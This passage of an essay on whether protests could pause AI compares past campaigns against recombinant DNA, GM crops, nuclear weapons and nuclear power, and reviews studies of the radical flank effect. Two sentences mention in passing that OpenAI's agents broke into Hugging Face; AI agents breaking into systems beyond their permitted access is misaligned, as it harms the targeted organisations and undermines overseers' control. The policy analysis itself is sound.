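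The biologists' pause shows that people can stop work over a danger much less certain than the one Amodei describes. Most of them would probably have thought a p(doom) like his absurd. But they were a small group of colleagues who all agreed to wait, so nobody lost much. AI also has few frontier laboratories, but halting for a quarter could cost one of them billions of dollars, and no common funder can punish a company that ignores a halt. AI also has no equivalent yet of a weakened bacterium that dies outside the laboratory, as OpenAI learned at Hugging Face.

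In a 2008 article in *Nature*, Berg wrote that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists already dominate AI. A government could still penalize companies that go ahead alone, as the NIH did with biologists, but it would have to do so by law.

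## Public campaigns against GM crops and nuclear technology

Paul Berg's colleagues could halt risky experiments in 1974 because they were doing the experiments themselves. Most people who want to halt AI have no AI research of their own to stop, so they are more like the Europeans who campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s and could only put pressure on companies and governments. The GM industry had a lot to lose, as worldwide sales of GM seed had risen from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, the year the European Union stopped approving new GM crops.

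### How Europe turned against GM crops

Charlie Harrison studied that campaign in *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, to see whether protests might also lead to a pause in AI. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians. He has taken part in several AI protests and says he tried to limit how much this affected his conclusions.

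In the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what GM technology was. In February 1996 British supermarkets began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheap, and it sold well. A month later the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither event involved GM crops, but newspapers began to write far more about GM food, and with more hostility. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

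The protests were small, and Harrison found no demonstration with tens of thousands of people. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters, and others undressed at the World Food Summit. Some activists destroyed crops in test fields, often secretly, to make research more expensive. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they could no longer hope to sell.

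Several governments, some of which included Green parties, banned EU-approved GM crops in 1997, before any big supermarket had acted against GM food. Friends of the Earth then put pressure on supermarkets. The British chain Iceland gave up GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other major European chains followed by spring 1999. That June, France, Italy, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU tightened its rules. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's council of ministers, four more than they needed. Harrison dates the halt in approvals from 1999 to 2002, but the EU did not approve another GM crop, a sweetcorn for import, until May 2004.

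The national bans came first, so the supermarkets probably strengthened a trend that campaigners and politicians had started. Harrison (2023) estimated in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that protests raised the chance of the halt by 30 to 50 percentage points, for example from 30–50% without them to 80% with them. This is a guess by someone who sympathises with protest, but the sequence of events makes it reasonable.

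The halt had lasting effects within Europe. In 2018 European farmers grew roughly 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. But European livestock farmers kept importing GM soya from the Americas, so the campaign mostly changed where farmers grew the crops. That change may satisfy someone who objects to GM maize in the next field, but a similar one would not protect against a danger that any one country can create for all the others. Harrison therefore applies the comparison only to a temporary pause led by the United States.

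### The Nuclear Freeze campaign

In the early 1980s, campaigners for a nuclear freeze asked the United States and the Soviet Union, which were in an arms race, to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Several million Americans signed petitions, about a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and voters in nine states passed referendums. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983. Neither country adopted the freeze, and in 1984 President Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported it.

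The campaign may still have had an indirect effect. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles, and in 1991 his successor signed another that cut long-range weapons. Harrison thinks protest raised the chance of Reagan's change of approach by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the treaties by 5 to 15. He spent only two to four hours on each history in this second study.

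Some of his evidence is weak. He writes that Reagan first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters and later told the protesters "I'm with you", but Reagan said "I'm with you" in April 1982 and suggested the manipulation that autumn. A remark from 1983 is more useful. Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue and things got "hotter and hotter", perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. This suggests that public opinion was on his mind.

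Reagan also hated nuclear weapons for his own reasons, and the two governments did not sign the treaties until Mikhail Gorbachev, who badly wanted an agreement, led the Soviet Union. By then the marches had shrunk. The lower end of Harrison's range for the treaties is therefore easier to defend than the upper end.

Even five points could have justified a day's march. Suppose the treaties cut the chance of a war that would kill a billion people by one percentage point, which is worth 10 million expected lives. If the campaign raised the chance of the treaties by 5 points, it saved

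10,000,000 × 0.05 = 500,000

expected lives, or half a life for each person who marched in New York. These figures are invented, and they ignore everyone else who campaigned. But they show why somebody who thinks a protest will probably fail may still have good reason to attend.

### Nuclear power: protests, accidents and costs

Campaigners against nuclear power had very different results in different countries. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares four of them.

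In the United States, people living near San Francisco stopped a planned nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in the early 1960s, and local groups like theirs grew into national ones. These groups never won a national ban, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. The country has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both in Georgia.

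The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979, too late to have started this collapse. Electricity demand had also been growing more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates hurt projects that took a decade to build. Protesters probably contributed through the regulators, but AI Impacts could not determine whether activists pursued higher costs as a strategy or whether regulators had little reason to care about delay. Korzekwa (2023) explains the second possibility in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, noting that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something that would have gone well.

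In Germany, the Fukushima accident mattered more. Local opposition to a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s helped create the Green Party, and a coalition that included the Greens later decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision. After the meltdowns in Japan in March 2011, huge crowds protested, the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and she reinstated the phase-out. Germany closed its last plants in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy expensive.

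The French saw the same pictures from Fukushima and had their own protesters, but they kept their reactors. France got about 70% of its electricity from them, so closing them would have been far more disruptive than in Germany. Its government had also committed the country to nuclear power after 1973 without a debate in parliament. Fukushima alone was therefore not enough to force a country to close its plants. In Germany, it led to closures with the help of a party that had opposed nuclear power for thirty years and was ready to take votes from Merkel. Harrison puts the effect of protest on the German decision at 10 to 30 points, which seems plausible.

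Italian voters rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94% of voters opposed the plan in 2011, a few months after Fukushima.

### How often societies turn a technology down

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, disputes a claim often made by people who say powerful AI is coming anyway, that nobody has ever held back a technology this valuable. His examples of technologies that were held back include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and a Soviet version of the internet. In a comment on his project, Maas said there were about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed further study. He thinks even a long list would miss cases, because historians write about the weapons that armies built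 and seldom about the ones they dropped at the planning stage.

AI Impacts uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others or ethical concerns. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere), and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. GM crops are on a longer list of cases it has not investigated.

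We can't tell from either list how often societies hold back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching for written work on restraint, a method suited to finding examples of restraint but not failures. If there have been 1,000 tempting technologies, 160 cases would make restraint fairly common, at 16%. If there have been 20,000, the rate would be under 1%. Harrison's second study has the same problem. He chose campaigns that had probably achieved something, so his percentages are little help in estimating a new campaign's chances.

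The reasons for restraint are often doubtful too. Maas writes that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because people saw petrol engines as more masculine, but poor batteries may be a simpler explanation. Korzekwa's main doubt about the AI Impacts cases is that the people who held back might not have gained much by going ahead. Releasing a Covid vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives but may not have earned Pfizer or Moderna much more, whereas AI companies can charge for what they build.

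Nuclear weapons are a rare case in which someone has counted the failures as well. According to Maas, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Ten states have built their own bomb, so roughly 70% of the programmes ended without one. Many of those governments gave up under American pressure or in return for American protection, and public campaigns made a difference in only a few. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s, but growing opposition would have split the governing party. Harrison gives protest between 1 and 15 points of credit for Sweden's decision, and also credits the cost of the weapons and doubts about their military value.

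### Do radicals help moderates?

Stop AI's sit-ins might make lawful groups like PauseAI look more reasonable, or they might make everyone who fears AI look dangerous. The sociologist Herbert Haines named this influence of radicals on moderates the radical flank effect. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes his study of donations to seven large American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Outside donors gave moderate groups much more in the late 1960s, when riots and the Black Power movement alarmed many white Americans. Some of the groups that became more radical lost white donors. But Congress was also passing civil rights laws in those years and foundations were taking up the cause, so the moderates might have raised more money anyway.

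Experiments can separate these causes. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had 2,772 people read about two activist groups. The first group either held peaceful demonstrations or used radical tactics, which in the animal rights version included blocking traffic and covering meat lorries in blood and entrails. The second was always the same moderate group.

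People who had just read about radical tactics supported the moderate group more. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and, on a longer scale, from 69.3 to 73.2 in one about climate change. Both gains are about 0.14 of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen person who had read about radicals would support the moderate group more than a randomly chosen person from the other condition about 54% of the time. Radical tactics reduced support for the animal rights group that used them by nearly a point. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading about the two groups in quick succession may have exaggerated the contrast between them.

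Radical demands did not have the same effect as radical tactics. If this holds for AI, MIRI's call for a worldwide halt won't by itself make a modest safety bill more popular, but protesters chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors might.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect in real life in a 2024 paper in *Nature Sustainability*. They surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026*, published by Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for climate protests. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. However, that year's United Nations climate conference opened the day before the protests began,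 and the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests.

The largest experiment, described in the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit. Its 8,001 French participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure, or about no protest. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. A more moderate group did not benefit either.

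The results of two smaller studies fall in between. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, in which blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists but not, as far as the researchers could tell, against climate action. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that radicals made moderates more popular in a British experiment with 485 people. In an American experiment with 455 people, the radicals became less popular themselves and did not make moderates more popular.

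So radicals reliably damage their own popularity and sometimes make moderates slightly more popular. Moderates are probably more likely to benefit when the public can easily tell the groups apart, as with Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil. AI safety groups are much less familiar, and many people would struggle to say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI. For a campaign that wants a law, the French result for policies matters more than the popularity of any group.

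All these experiments measure what people think soon after reading a description. A 2020 paper by the political scientist Omar Wasow instead studied how Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected votes. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. Non-violent protest was especially effective at changing news coverage and opinion when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters.

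Violence had the opposite effect. Wasow used the weather after Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968 to separate the effect of violence from other causes. Rain kept people indoors, so rainier places had less rioting for a reason unrelated to their politics. He estimated that the violence moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election. The range is wide and rests on one month's weather, but even its lower end is evidence against the idea that arson at Sam Altman's house could help to pass a law.

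### When campaigners block something useful

A successful campaign can do a lot of damage if the danger it opposes turns out to be small. AI Impacts cites a study of Germany, which closed about half of its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel instead. Each year the closures added $1.6 billion in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and saved $0.2 billion in waste and accident risk. Air pollution also killed about 1,100 more people a year. The campaigners had compared nuclear power with a perfectly safe alternative, but coal often replaced it.

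Opponents of GM crops made a similar mistake. In 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences found no sound evidence that foods from GM crops were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. By then, a review of 147 studies had found that GM crops raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in poor countries. Campaigners also fought Golden Rice, which scientists had altered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, a cause of blindness and death in children. In 2014 two economists estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because the rice was delayed. The campaigners are responsible for only part of the delay, because developers also had trouble breeding varieties that yielded well.

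Korzekwa also describes how opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but have helped to stop the small experiments that might show whether it is. A badly designed halt to AI could likewise forbid the research needed to decide when the halt should end.

A person who fears extinction has a better excuse for accepting such costs. Suppose advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, so that a year's delay costs 10 million. With 8 billion lives at stake, the delay is worth it if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than

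10,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.125%

or an eighth of a percentage point. Most safety advocates think a well-used year would achieve far more than that. Opponents of GM maize could not have made this argument, because nobody had a serious reason to think it might kill everyone. But the calculation only works if the halt actually reduces the risk, and campaigners who never say what evidence would change their minds will find it hard to notice if it doesn't.

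### What AI campaigners have and lack

In 2023 Harrison thought AI protesters had a worried public on their side, but no support from a party in power and no event as alarming as mad cow disease. Since then OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and several state attorneys general have gone to court. Other conditions have become worse for the protesters. Harrison believed that AI companies were spending less on lobbying than the biotechnology industry, which spent more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003, but one industry-backed committee, Leading the Future, has since started with more than $100 million.

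Harrison also doubted that boycotts would work, partly because AI companies were not trying to make money soon; OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic takes in almost $17 billion a quarter and has shareholders to please. But AI is still harder to boycott than GM food. A supermarket could replace GM soya with ordinary soya without its customers tasting the difference, whereas a business that gives up AI loses something it uses every day. If the business only switches to another AI company, it does not slow AI development.

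Campaigners against AI can also win fewer partial victories. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one, so each plant that protesters stop makes them safer, in their own view. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, a campaign that stopped nine companies out of ten might achieve very little. Inspectors can also recognise a half-built reactor, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

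Opponents of GM crops also had the advantage that a company needed the EU's permission to sell a new crop, so five governments could block it by refusing to vote yes. An American AI company can train a model without asking anyone, so campaigners can stop it only by winning a new law or a court order. If Congress passed the compulsory testing that Amodei asked for in June 2026, campaigners could try to block permission for a model, but only after the company had trained it.
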